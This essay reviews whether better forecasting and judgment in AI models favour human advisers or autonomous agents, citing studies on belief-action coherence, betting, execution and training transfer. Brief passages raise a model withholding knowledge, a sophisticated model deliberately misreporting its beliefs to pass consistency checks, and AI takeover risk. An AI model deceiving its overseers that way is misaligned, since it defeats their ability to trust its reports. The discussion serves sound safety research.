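LawZero's distinction between predictors and agents may be less sharp than its examples suggest. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, but not an ordinary classifier. In a comment on LawZero's proposal, raymond d pointed out that one could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Whether that classifier is an agent then depends on whether people call its outputs "classifications" or "moves", not on any feature of the model. It becomes a chess player once someone adds a few lines of code to play the top-rated move, and every improvement in its ratings then makes it play better.

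LawZero can answer that the origin of the ratings still matters. A classifier that learned from a fixed collection of games has never gained anything by distracting an opponent, and its owner can avoid *unwanted* agency by not attaching the extra code. But this addresses the worry about hidden goals, while raymond d's example is about capability, in which the classifier and the player are equal.

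*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* attacks the design from another direction.

A LessWrong post argues that nobody can work out what causes what without either making causal assumptions or taking actions, so a predictor that only studies data would fall behind systems that explore. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes precede effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The author answered that a system relying on these would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

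The criticism goes too far, because someone other than the predictor can take the necessary actions. The data that Bengio and colleagues have in mind include medical studies and replicated experiments, and anyone who reads the results of a randomised drug trial can learn the drug's effect. But the predictor can't run the next experiment itself. If that turns out to be a serious handicap, Scientist AI will be a worse adviser as well as a worse component for agents, and developers will be tempted to let it act.

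LawZero's best reply to the fungibility argument is probably that a better predictor can be used as a guardrail to stop agents, as well as to guide them. This benefit is mixed, since a guardrail that raises fewer false alarms also lets a company give its agents more freedom.

### Understanding the world and building technology

Developers could choose which kinds of judgment to improve instead of withholding goals. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), wants AI to get better at understanding and predicting the world relative to its ability to build new technologies. He counts forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, AI research, biological research and robotics as building.

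Finnveden suspects, but isn't confident, that this would reduce risk. New technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding could help people avoid both. Most powerful people don't want AI to take over, but many may underestimate the danger. Finnveden's estimate of the chance of a takeover would more than halve if people could be expected to hold well-calibrated beliefs about the danger.

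To favour understanding, it has to differ from building in ways that developers can exploit. Finnveden gives four differences:

- **Feedback.** Building usually provides better feedback. A programmer can test code in seconds, but a diplomat may never learn whether a different offer would have worked.
- **Mathematical models.** Precise models are easier to make and more useful in building. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has comparable equations for a coalition government.
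- **Modularity.** Technology divides more easily into specialised parts. A battery designer can ignore elections, while someone forecasting a trade war needs economics, history and some knowledge of the people involved.
- **Politics.** Political bias is a bigger problem for understanding. Party loyalty affects views on tariffs more than views on battery chemistry.

All four have exceptions, as Finnveden accepts, but they may hold often enough that different methods work best on each side. For example, methods for checking answers that no test can settle should help policy analysis more than coding.

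The difference in feedback has already shrunk for short-range forecasting, because developers can now train on resolved questions. In 2024, Finnveden recommended having AI generate and resolve such questions in bulk, and developers have since begun to do so. This matters because Finnveden also advises against work that industry has strong reasons to do anyway, such as making models into better agents, since extra effort there changes little about which abilities arrive first. Models remain harder to train on forecasts more than a year ahead, because developers can't wait for the outcomes.

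Suppose someone tells an agent to get a port expansion approved. It has to work out how councillors will vote, whom they listen to, and how residents will react to a press campaign. It gets slow feedback, has no precise equations, needs many kinds of evidence, and will fail if political bias distorts its view of the residents. A mayor's adviser faces the same difficulties, because all four of Finnveden's differences describe the problem rather than who uses the answer.

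| | A person decides | An agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A minister asks how a rival will respond to a tariff | A program plans and runs a lobbying campaign |
| Building | An engineer asks how to make a chip faster | A program designs the chip and orders the parts |

Finnveden's distinction is between the rows of this table, while the fungibility argument is about the columns. Improving understanding can still favour advisers over some agents, such as a coding agent, which gains little from a better forecast of a trade war. But it doesn't favour advisers over agents with strategic aims.

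Those may be the agents that matter most. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a LessWrong post, argues that common milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" don't identify the capabilities that would put humanity past a point of no return. Its subtitle recommends focusing on "strategically superhuman agents". If strategic ability is what makes an agent dangerous, then geopolitical strategy, which Finnveden lists under understanding, is one of the riskier things to improve. But faster AI research could also produce strategic ability, along with other capabilities, so a developer who neglects strategy in favour of coding may not make the world safer.

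### Getting the reasons out of a model

Another of Finnveden's observations does distinguish advisers from autonomous agents. A model trained to predict the stock market could develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only the projected prices. Those are enough for a trading program that buys whatever the model predicts will rise, but a finance minister who wants to know whether falling bank shares are the start of a crisis needs the hypothesis behind the projections.

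In this case a gain in judgment helps the agent immediately but helps the person only after further work, so the skill isn't fully interchangeable between the two uses, and the difference favours the agent. The case also suggests a way to favour people, since extracting knowledge already in a model would help the minister without adding to the trading program's profits.

Several research areas aim at this. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting a model to reveal what it knows even where nobody can check and reward honest answers directly. *Scalable oversight* means giving human overseers AI help to judge work they couldn't judge alone. Finnveden wants such research to increase how much knowledge developers can use for their goals, relative to how much an AI could use for its own.

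LawZero's generator has a similar purpose, since it has to put the hypotheses behind a forecast into words. Bengio accepts that this is a partial solution. According to a summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a model could hold beliefs it can't express in language.

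However, knowledge elicited for the minister can also be given to agents. Once a model has explained why it expects a banking crisis, someone can paste the explanation into the instructions of an agent that negotiates loans. Finnveden describes these research areas as ways to elicit stronger capabilities towards *arbitrary* goals, and a company's goal may be to build a more capable agent. Elicitation most clearly helps people more than agents when the agent already makes full use of the knowledge, as the trading program does.

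### Training for wisdom

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong argues for improving a different set of skills. Leong proposes that groups concerned with AI safety use AI advisers to become wiser, then use that wisdom to build better advisers. Wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question, so each gain could make the next easier. Leong defines wisdom broadly, giving the example of a coalition that strategises, coordinates and persuades others without manipulating them.

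Leong expects this to add less to dangerous capabilities than ordinary AI progress does. The wisest people don't all have exceptional intellectual power, so fairly weak models might be enough. Reckless people are also less likely to want wisdom when they could have more impressive capabilities. If they did pursue it, their own poor judgment would hold them back, because people play an active part in the system Leong has in mind. They might not know what to ask a wise adviser, or might ignore the answer. They might also listen and become less reckless.

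The training method is also meant to limit the spillover. Leong, in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, prefers to train separate models to imitate particular people the developers consider wise, with as little reinforcement learning as possible. It may take years to find out whether advice was wise, but developers can check an imitation much more easily by asking the person imitated. Users may also trust the models less blindly when the imitated advisers disagree with one another.

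How well this works depends on what wisdom includes. A reckless actor may well not want wisdom that includes caring about other people and questioning one's own aims. But those parts of wisdom don't explain why a coalition would become better at strategy. The parts that do, such as judging whom to trust and avoiding large mistakes, are useful to a hedge fund, an army or a political campaign, any of which might pay for a product sold as "strategic judgment". A program could consult an imitation of a great strategist as easily as a person could.

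In a note to the essay, Leong also concedes that OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, makes it less likely that weak models will be enough. In later comments on LessWrong, Leong worried that "most wisdom capabilities might be acceleratory", and that work of this kind might be a key bottleneck for capabilities. If so, doing that work would speed up the systems that Leong wanted to get ahead of.

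*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an essay from the same competition, gives a reason to expect this. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition, and compares it to the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network almost instantly estimates which moves in a position are strong, and a separate search then explores how the game might continue. Without these estimates, there would be far too many continuations to search.

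The essay's own concern is that people can't check an intuition. AlphaGo's network can produce a move but can't explain it, and a wise AI might likewise give advice that its user has to take on faith. The essay therefore favors AI that reasons carefully in steps a person can follow, with wise moral judgments left to people for now.

The comparison with AlphaGo also suggests that, of the skills people call wisdom, an intuition for promising plans may help agents most. Even an agent with flawless forecasts has too many possible plans to examine, and this intuition removes most of that search. The agent can act on the intuition directly, whereas an adviser's client also needs reasons.

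## Whether a model acts on what it predicts

The program that books backup suppliers always acts on its forecast, because a line of code compares the forecast with a threshold. Many agents have no such line. A language model forms an estimate and picks the action itself, and nothing forces the action to fit the estimate. If a backup is worth booking whenever the risk of a supply failure is above 9%, and the model estimates the risk at 12% but still doesn't book it, a more accurate forecast won't help.

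A person who reads the same 12% can still book the backup, so such a gap between belief and action would give advised people an advantage over agents, at least while it lasted. "Belief" here means only the probability that a model states when asked, or that researchers infer from its outputs.

### Contradictions within a single answer

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured the gap between what models predict and how they act. They tested six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 200 short cases drawn from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. One case describes a 27-year-old student who passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. The model first estimates how likely the student is to drop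 out, with no mention of any decision. In a separate conversation, it gets the same evidence and is told that unnecessary support costs 100 and that failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. It must then state its probability again and choose whether to intervene.

Under the threshold rule, the model should intervene if its probability is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Four other pairs of costs put the threshold at 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%. The researchers also worded every decision in eight ways, for instance as an insurance premium, a bet with a bookmaker, or a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the outcome. Repeating each decision once brought the total to 16,000 prompts, none of which stated the threshold.

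The design separates two mistakes. One is for a model to change its predicted probability that the student will drop out when only the stakes have changed, even though the cost of support isn't evidence about that. The other is to keep the probability steady but choose an action that doesn't follow from it.

When the models had to answer immediately, both mistakes were common. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Choosing at random would contradict it half the time, so the worst models did about as well as chance. The larger models did hardly any better than the smaller ones. Mentioning the stakes also moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers.

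These mistakes affect advisers as well as agents. The results distinguish reporting a probability from using one, and many advisers do both. If a user explains what is at stake and asks "What should I do?", the model gives a distorted probability and a recommendation that may not fit it. Users can avoid both mistakes by asking only for a probability and making the decision themselves.

### How much reasoning and training repair

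The simplest remedy was to let the models reason before answering. When prompted to work out each option's expected value step by step, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions, while the smaller models still did so in 15% to 50%. Reasoning helped less with keeping probabilities stable, which still moved by 10 to 27 points once the stakes appeared.

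Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the action that follows from it. The examples didn't include whether the student dropped out, so the models could learn from them how to act on a probability but not how to forecast better. The training was modest, with two passes over the data on a single graphics processor. It adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged.

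When models answered immediately, the training reduced contradictions in every model and every test, and cut the movement in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. The researchers had left five of the 20 subjects out of the training to check whether the models had learned a general procedure. Five of the six models contradicted themselves slightly more often on these new subjects than on familiar ones, by at most 3 percentage points, and the sixth did so less often.

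The fine-tuned models did worse on new kinds of payoff. The eight wordings fall into four classes, and when training left out a whole class, such as the two wordings that involve bets and tradable contracts, the models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Models that had learned to reason through the calculation did best overall, and the three strongest contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions on familiar wordings. Yet on an unfamiliar class, three of the six reasoned worse than they had before training. They seem to have learned partly how to weigh costs and partly how to recognise a few standard layouts. The pattern was reversed for keeping a belief steady, where new wordings hardly mattered but new subjects made beliefs move two to three times as much.

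The weakness with new payoffs could matter a good deal for agents. An agent running a lobbying campaign isn't shown its costs as an insurance premium, and has to work out from a messy situation what the campaign would lose by waiting. But an adviser to that campaign has to recognise the same payoffs before it can recommend anything.

The repair also shows how easily work on advice can improve agents. Yamin and colleagues wanted small models that could support decisions where data has to stay on the premises or a large model would be too slow or expensive. They also trained the models to notice when a necessary cost is missing, which is useful mainly for advising. But a model that reliably turns a probability and two costs into the right action is also a better component for an agent, and any later improvement in its forecasts will then improve its actions.

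### Bets against a model's own forecast

Much larger models have failed similar tests. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their confidence in answers to questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Separately, they showed each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their own forecasts more often than not.

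A model might reasonably adjust its forecast toward the market's probability, but that can't explain bets on the wrong side. Suppose it gives an event 70%, the market price is 90%, and it moves to 80%. The price is still too high, so it should bet against the event. A model that bets on the event may be backing the outcome it rates more likely and ignoring the price. In a warm-up with a fair coin at odds of 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, but the warm-up couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

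The other two experiments gave milder results. In one, models could look up the answer to a trivia question. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. Models mostly searched more and gave in more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models searching was almost unrelated to confidence.

The most relevant result for the fungibility argument is that a model's calibration barely predicted how consistently it acted on its confidence. Across the experiments, the average correlation between the two was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. These figures are rough because only seven models were tested, but they suggest that a developer who improves calibration shouldn't count on better decisions as a result, whereas improving general capability seems to bring some consistency.

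Part of the gap between what a model predicts and how it acts may come from how researchers measure belief. Pal and colleagues found that a model's actions matched the confidence inferred from its repeated answers (0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1) better than the confidence it stated (0.36), although the two measures were about equally well calibrated. They accept that a model may have no single internal confidence that guides everything it does.

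A model's stated confidence can match its actions and still be a poor guide to whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested how well Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence predicted its behavior and its accuracy on factual questions, using a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The confidence scored 0.94 for predicting whether the model would decline to answer, but only 0.52 for predicting whether its answer was right. A model can also act faithfully on a false belief. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that all the models it tested were overconfident about their own chances of success.

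When a model's stated confidence is informative, ordinary code can act on it even if the model doesn't. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models abstain from questions and penalised wrong answers. The models kept answering even when the penalties were high, and scored far worse than a rule that abstained whenever their stated confidence was too low.

### Actions that contain more than the stated belief

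Stronger reasoning models come much closer to acting on the probabilities they give. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, given the same patient, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

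Nobody knows what utilities a model applies to a missed diagnosis, so the researchers looked for patterns that should hold whatever those utilities are. For example, a model should be more likely to diagnose a condition as the probability it gives that condition rises. Llama 4 Scout on the fever task was the only one of 16 combinations of model and task that clearly broke this pattern.

For the other check, suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses some of them and clears the rest. If the 30% reflects everything the model has gathered about these patients, the two groups should be ill equally often. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model based its decisions partly on evidence that the 30% didn't reflect. Every combination failed this check to some degree, but for GPT-5 with extensive reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, knowing the decision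 reduced the error in predicting the illness by only about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

This discrepancy favours the agent. In the betting experiment, the models often made worse bets than their own forecasts supported. Here, the model's decision contained information about the patient that its probability didn't, so a doctor who received only the probability would miss information that an automated system would use. The doctor could get it by also asking for the model's recommendation.

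Passing both checks wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport on purpose and still pass.

### From accurate forecasts to trading returns

Profit is a poor measure of forecasting, though trading seems like a natural way to test whether agents benefit from forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, explains that a trader can raise profits by betting heavily on near-certain events without predicting anything well. Doing so doesn't improve a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), therefore recommends reporting forecast scores separately from returns and trading costs. Preseen's founder says its AI made $2 million on Kalshi, but that figure depends on the size of the bets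 as well as the quality of the forecasts.

Conversely, a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. In an invented example, a forecaster bets $1 on each of two events, buying contracts that pay $1 if the event happens.

| | True chance | Market price | Forecast | Expected result of a $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 80% | $0.50 | 70% | +$0.60 |
| Event B | 1% | $0.05 | 10% | −$0.80 |

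The forecaster's squared errors, measured from the true chances, add up to 0.018, and the market's add up to 0.092. The forecaster is far more accurate but still has an expected loss of $0.20. Event B causes the loss because its contracts are so cheap that $1 buys 20 of them.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) proves that a suitable betting rule, which it calls "proper", removes this puzzle by tying profit to accuracy. One simple rule that does so is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast p and the price m. If the true chance is q, each contract earns q − m on average, so the expected profit is proportional to

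(p − m)(q − m) = ½[(m − q)² − (p − q)² + (p − m)²].

The first two terms in the brackets are the market's squared error minus the forecaster's, and the last term is never negative. Before fees, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market on average therefore has a positive expected profit. In the example, the rule might buy 20 contracts on event A and 5 on event B, for an expected gain of $6.00 on A and an expected loss of $0.20 on B.

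*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* examined thousands of archived AI forecasts and found that proper betting was the only strategy that reliably turned accuracy into returns. In a live trial, an agent built on Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi with $200. Over 26 trading days, it made 1,605 forecasts and completed 236 trades, returning 24.2% after trimming. The trial was short and involved very little money, so much of the result could be due to luck.

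Other trading benchmarks also suggest that an agent's results depend heavily on how it acts on its forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster the same and changed only how the agent selected markets, sized its bets and limited its risks. These changes improved its results substantially, though the sample was modest. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent built on gpt-4.1-nano, a small model, lost more than an agent that traded at random, largely because it traded much more.

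An agent can make a good forecast and then fail to use it well, but programmers can often prevent this without making the model any better at deciding. They can have the model make only the forecast and write the betting rule themselves in code. This works well in markets, where the options and payoffs are already numbers. It helps much less when an agent has to decide whether to offend one ally to win over another.

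### What training rewards a model for doing

Some decisions require an agent to give up a good result now to learn something. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemma 2 models do this by having them press buttons with unknown average rewards. A standard algorithm scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, then picks the button with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as a button gets more presses, which keeps the algorithm from settling on a button because of a lucky early reward.

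The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even then, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the one the algorithm favoured only 21% of the time.

The failure had simple remedies. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it almost matched the algorithm. An extra reward for trying new buttons during training raised the share that a model explored from 50% to 70%. Training a model on the algorithm's demonstrations made it about as good as the algorithm.

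Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, come closest to isolating the cause. They trained small networks on a game where the agent guesses a hidden answer. Before guessing, it can request clues from various tools, each unreliable to a known degree, but every request reduces the prize. Some networks received a reward only for the final result, while others received a score after each request for the immediate progress it brought.

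A simple readout of the networks' internal activity recovered the probability each network assigned to each possible answer. The readout was almost equally accurate for both kinds of network, with errors of 0.021 and 0.024 on a scale where an uninformative readout scores about 1. But the networks used this information very differently. In 1,024 situations where planning ahead and taking the best immediate step call for different actions, networks rewarded for the final result planned ahead 89% of the time. Networks rewarded for each step planned ahead 11% of the time and took the best immediate step 87% of the time.

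In this game, an ideal player who plans ahead scores 0.770 on average, while an ideal short-sighted player scores 0.716. When the researchers gradually increased the credit each purchase received for later progress, the networks switched from short-sighted play to planning. The difference between the two rewards also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model given the game in ordinary English.

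Either forecasting or deciding can therefore change while the other stays almost the same. Models can still learn to make good decisions. If a developer rewards an agent for final results, it will use its beliefs to plan. An adviser could also learn the short-sighted rule if its training rewarded each suggestion for looking like immediate progress.

### Carrying out a long plan

Even an agent that chooses well has to carry out its choice, which may take hundreds of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution on its own in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by removing the need for planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words paired with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

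Almost every model got the first step right. But without reasoning before each answer, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Mistakes also led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, its accuracy at turn 100 fell, and larger models were no more resistant. The exceptions were Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step didn't prevent the decline.

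The number of steps a model could complete at once also varied greatly. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning completed no more than six. These models are all from 2025. The task, adding numbers, is also much simpler than running a project, where an agent can notice and undo a mistake.

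Small gains in reliability matter a great deal over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, the longest task that the agent completes with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 of them. At 99.9%, the figure is 693.

Execution is separate from judgment, but an agent benefits less from better choices when it fails to carry some of them out. Suppose better judgment yields 10 more right choices in every 100, as in the earlier example, and each plan has 50 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes 61% of its plans and gets about six extra successes. At 99.9%, it completes 95% and gets between nine and ten. A company that improves execution just because it wants to sell a better coding agent would also make good forecasts more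 valuable to agents. People who take an AI's advice but carry out the plan without AI help would gain nothing from that improvement.

### A defect or a lasting division

The evidence suggests that developers can mostly fix a model's failure to act on its predictions. Reasoning alone eliminated most contradictions in models of only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and brief fine-tuning removed many more without improving any forecasts. Such simple remedies shouldn't have worked so well if judging and acting were deeply separate faculties.

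The worst failures also come from weak models. The Gemma 2 models that didn't act on their own calculations had at most 27 billion parameters, the networks in the clue-buying game were tiny, and the models that bet against their own forecasts date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, one of the strongest models in any of these studies of coherence, had only a small gap. But it faced different tasks from the models that bet badly, so size and reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Nobody has yet run the same tests on the best models of late 2026.

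The gap is most likely to persist in decisions with unfamiliar payoffs. Fine-tuning transferred poorly to them, and a programmer can't write a rule for consequences that nobody has quantified. Until developers solve this, a better forecast may be more useful to a competent person than to an agent in messy strategic work. But this applies only to people who weigh the stakes themselves, because someone who asks the model to weigh them depends on the same skill that the agent lacks.

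## Whether training in judgment carries over to agent tasks

Training a model to forecast changes its weights, which may or may not make it better at agent tasks such as finding a product in an online shop or fixing software. If the training does help, anyone who builds a better forecaster also gets a somewhat better agent, even before writing the code that runs the model in a loop.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a reason to expect some transfer. A model that acts can learn to predict both which action to take next and what the world will send back afterwards. If h is the history so far, a the action and o the next observation, then

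P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) · P(o | h, a).

The first factor on the right is the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, and the second is its world model. A single network can learn both and may use the same internal features for each. But either can improve while the other stays the same, so only experiments can show how much training in prediction helps with acting.

### Predicting the results of actions

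The best evidence for transfer comes from agents that learn to predict what their own actions will do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. The attempts also record what happened after each action, but standard training does not use this record. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, PaW, that uses it to train the same model to predict the text the environment returned after each action. After training, the agent acts as an ordinary one does, without simulating anything first.

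The tests of PaW covered ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, WebShop, a simulated shop with more than 110,000 products, and questions that require searching. The baseline was the same model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without prediction. PaW raised the success rate of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters by about 8 percentage points on both ALFWorld and WebShop. A model with 7 billion parameters gained 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. Results on the search questions improved by about one point.

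Lu and colleagues tested whether any extra text to predict would have helped, just by giving the model more practice. They trained some agents on shuffled records, which paired each action with the result of a different one, and others on random text.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
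| With PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With shuffled results | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random text | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With true results but the usual training penalty | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the results didn't belong to the actions, so the agents had learned something about what actions do.

The last row shows that agents trained to predict with the usual penalty did worse than agents that weren't trained to predict, apparently because too much of the training went into details that no decision depends on. The usual penalty for language models is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. It pushes on the weights with a strength of 1 − p, which is greatest for words that nobody could guess, such as a product's serial number. PaW instead uses a penalty of 1 − p, which pushes with a strength of p(1 − p). For a word with a probability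 of 1%, that reduces the push from 0.99 to about 0.01.

PaW helped most where ordinary training had failed. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters succeeded at WebShop only 4% of the time after reinforcement learning, because it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. With PaW, it could also learn from its failures, and it succeeded 62% of the time. Some of the benefit carried over to a different environment. Agents trained only on household chores succeeded at WebShop 10.8% of the time with PaW and 5.7% without it.

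This is good evidence that some gains in prediction transfer to agents, but the models were small and the tasks simple. The agents also learned to predict the results of their own actions, in the same settings where they would act or in similar ones. Predicting what a shop's website will show after a click is very different from predicting an election.

### Forecasts that only look like forecasts

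In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent to write down, before it acts, what it expects to happen and how likely its plan is to succeed. They tried the obvious method, which is to fine-tune a model on examples of such notes and then apply reinforcement learning. Their 2-billion-parameter model learned to produce a note in the right format more than 96% of the time.

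The notes made little difference to the model's results. After fine-tuning, it averaged 37.4 on seven sets of search questions, against 38.2 for a version that wrote no notes. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 47.0 with notes and 46.1 without. On competition mathematics, both versions averaged 28.0. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up slightly worse at search with notes than without.

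One of the questions was who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder. In its note, the model predicted that a search would provide a direct answer and gave the plan 100% confidence. This forecast would fit almost any question, so it can't help the agent decide which search to run. Zhang and colleagues call the problem a "format-capability gap".

Their remedy starts much earlier in training, with 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of recorded agent runs. At a random point in a run, they inserted a summary of what happened later and another model's estimate of the chance of success. Since the summary comes before the events it describes, the model has to learn to anticipate them. A few thousand examples then taught it when to write such notes. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded notes whose keywords turned up in later events, and confidence that matched the results.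 If I is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a stated confidence of q earns

I − (q − I)².

A confidence of 90% scores 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. The agent also used its confidence to judge which steps were promising.

The complete method scored 50.6 on search and 29.5 on mathematics, while the best rival method on each scored 48.7 and 28.6. With ordinary reinforcement learning in the last stage, the search score was 49.1. This comparison comes closest to testing whether better calibration helps an agent, and it suggests a small benefit. But the agent was forecasting its own success at the task, a narrower skill than forecasting world events.

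Another comparison suggests that foresight doesn't automatically improve actions. When the researchers gave a model the early training but never taught it to write notes, it scored 45.2 on search, slightly below the 46.1 of a model without that training. The ability to anticipate events seems to have helped only once the agent stated its forecasts before acting. PaW's agents didn't need to state their forecasts, perhaps because they learned to predict and to act at the same time, from the same attempts. Differences of about a point in one small model could also be noise.

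### Smaller errors and the same choice

Even accurate predictions about an agent's own actions may not improve its plans. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict how a scene will look after a series of movements. A planner proposes many series, uses the model to predict the result of each, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The tasks included pushing a block into position and moving a cube.

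The researchers fixed 128 candidate plans for each situation and ran them all in a simulator, so they knew which plan was best. They then trained the models further, in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of plan improved very unevenly. With one model on the block-pushing task, training closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those it would have made knowing the true outcomes. On the cube task, no recipe detectably improved the choices.

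This happens because a planner only compares plans. If three plans would really end 4, 5 and 9 cm from the goal, a model that predicts 14, 15 and 19 cm is wrong by 10 cm every time, but the planner still picks the best plan. If the model instead predicts 6, 5 and 9 cm, its average error is less than 1 cm, but the planner picks the second-best plan.

The researchers separate out the part of the error that can change a choice. If c is a plan's true cost (here its distance from the goal) and ĉ is the predicted cost, then multiplying all the predictions by a positive number a, or adding the same number b to them, never changes which plan looks best. The *decision-relevant residual*, D, is whatever error remains after the best adjustment of this kind:

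D = min over a > 0 and b of the largest |aĉ + b − c| among the plans.

The chosen plan can be worse than the best one by at most 2D. In the example, subtracting 10 corrects the first model completely, so D is zero. For the second model, the best adjustment is to subtract 1, which leaves its estimate for every plan off by 1 cm. Its chosen plan can therefore be up to 2 cm worse than the best one, and in this case is 1 cm worse.

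Two of the 18 combinations show the difference. Training reduced the average squared error by 23% in both the block-pushing case above and one of the cube cases, but it reduced the decision-relevant residual by 19% in the first and only 3% in the second. Across all 18, reductions in squared error predicted improvements in planning fairly well (rank correlation 0.61), but reductions in the residual predicted them more reliably (0.82).

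Considering more plans doesn't solve the problem. When several plans are almost equally good, the planner tends to pick the one with the most inflated score, and the more such plans it considers, the larger that error is likely to be. On the block-pushing task, combining the scores of three separately trained copies of a model raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%, while giving a single copy three times as many plans to choose from didn't help.

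An error that planners can ignore may matter a great deal to people. Suppose a system overestimates every supplier's delivery time by ten days. Correcting this wouldn't change which supplier is fastest, so an agent that only picks the fastest supplier would gain nothing. A manager who has to tell customers when their goods will arrive would gain a lot. So would an agent with that job, because the benefit depends on how the forecast is used.

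### Training on resolved questions

Forecasters such as Mantic's learn from world events rather than from the results of their own actions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* applies this kind of training to questions without a list of options, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A language model drafted about 745,000 questions from news articles, and filters kept 52,000. Many of the drafts gave away the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse.

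The reward also had to encourage models to look for answers to hard questions. The model states an answer and a probability q, and a version of the Brier score gives it 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, a model that gives that guess with q = 0.05 earns only 0.0025 on average, so training hardly encourages it to look for the guess. Models trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for each right answer cut that to about 4% and made the forecasts more accurate.

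*FutureWorld* (2026) extends the method by generating about 2,000 questions a day about events that haven't happened yet and updating the model once the outcomes are known. In *Future-as-Label*, the gains also held on questions that Metaculus had written independently.

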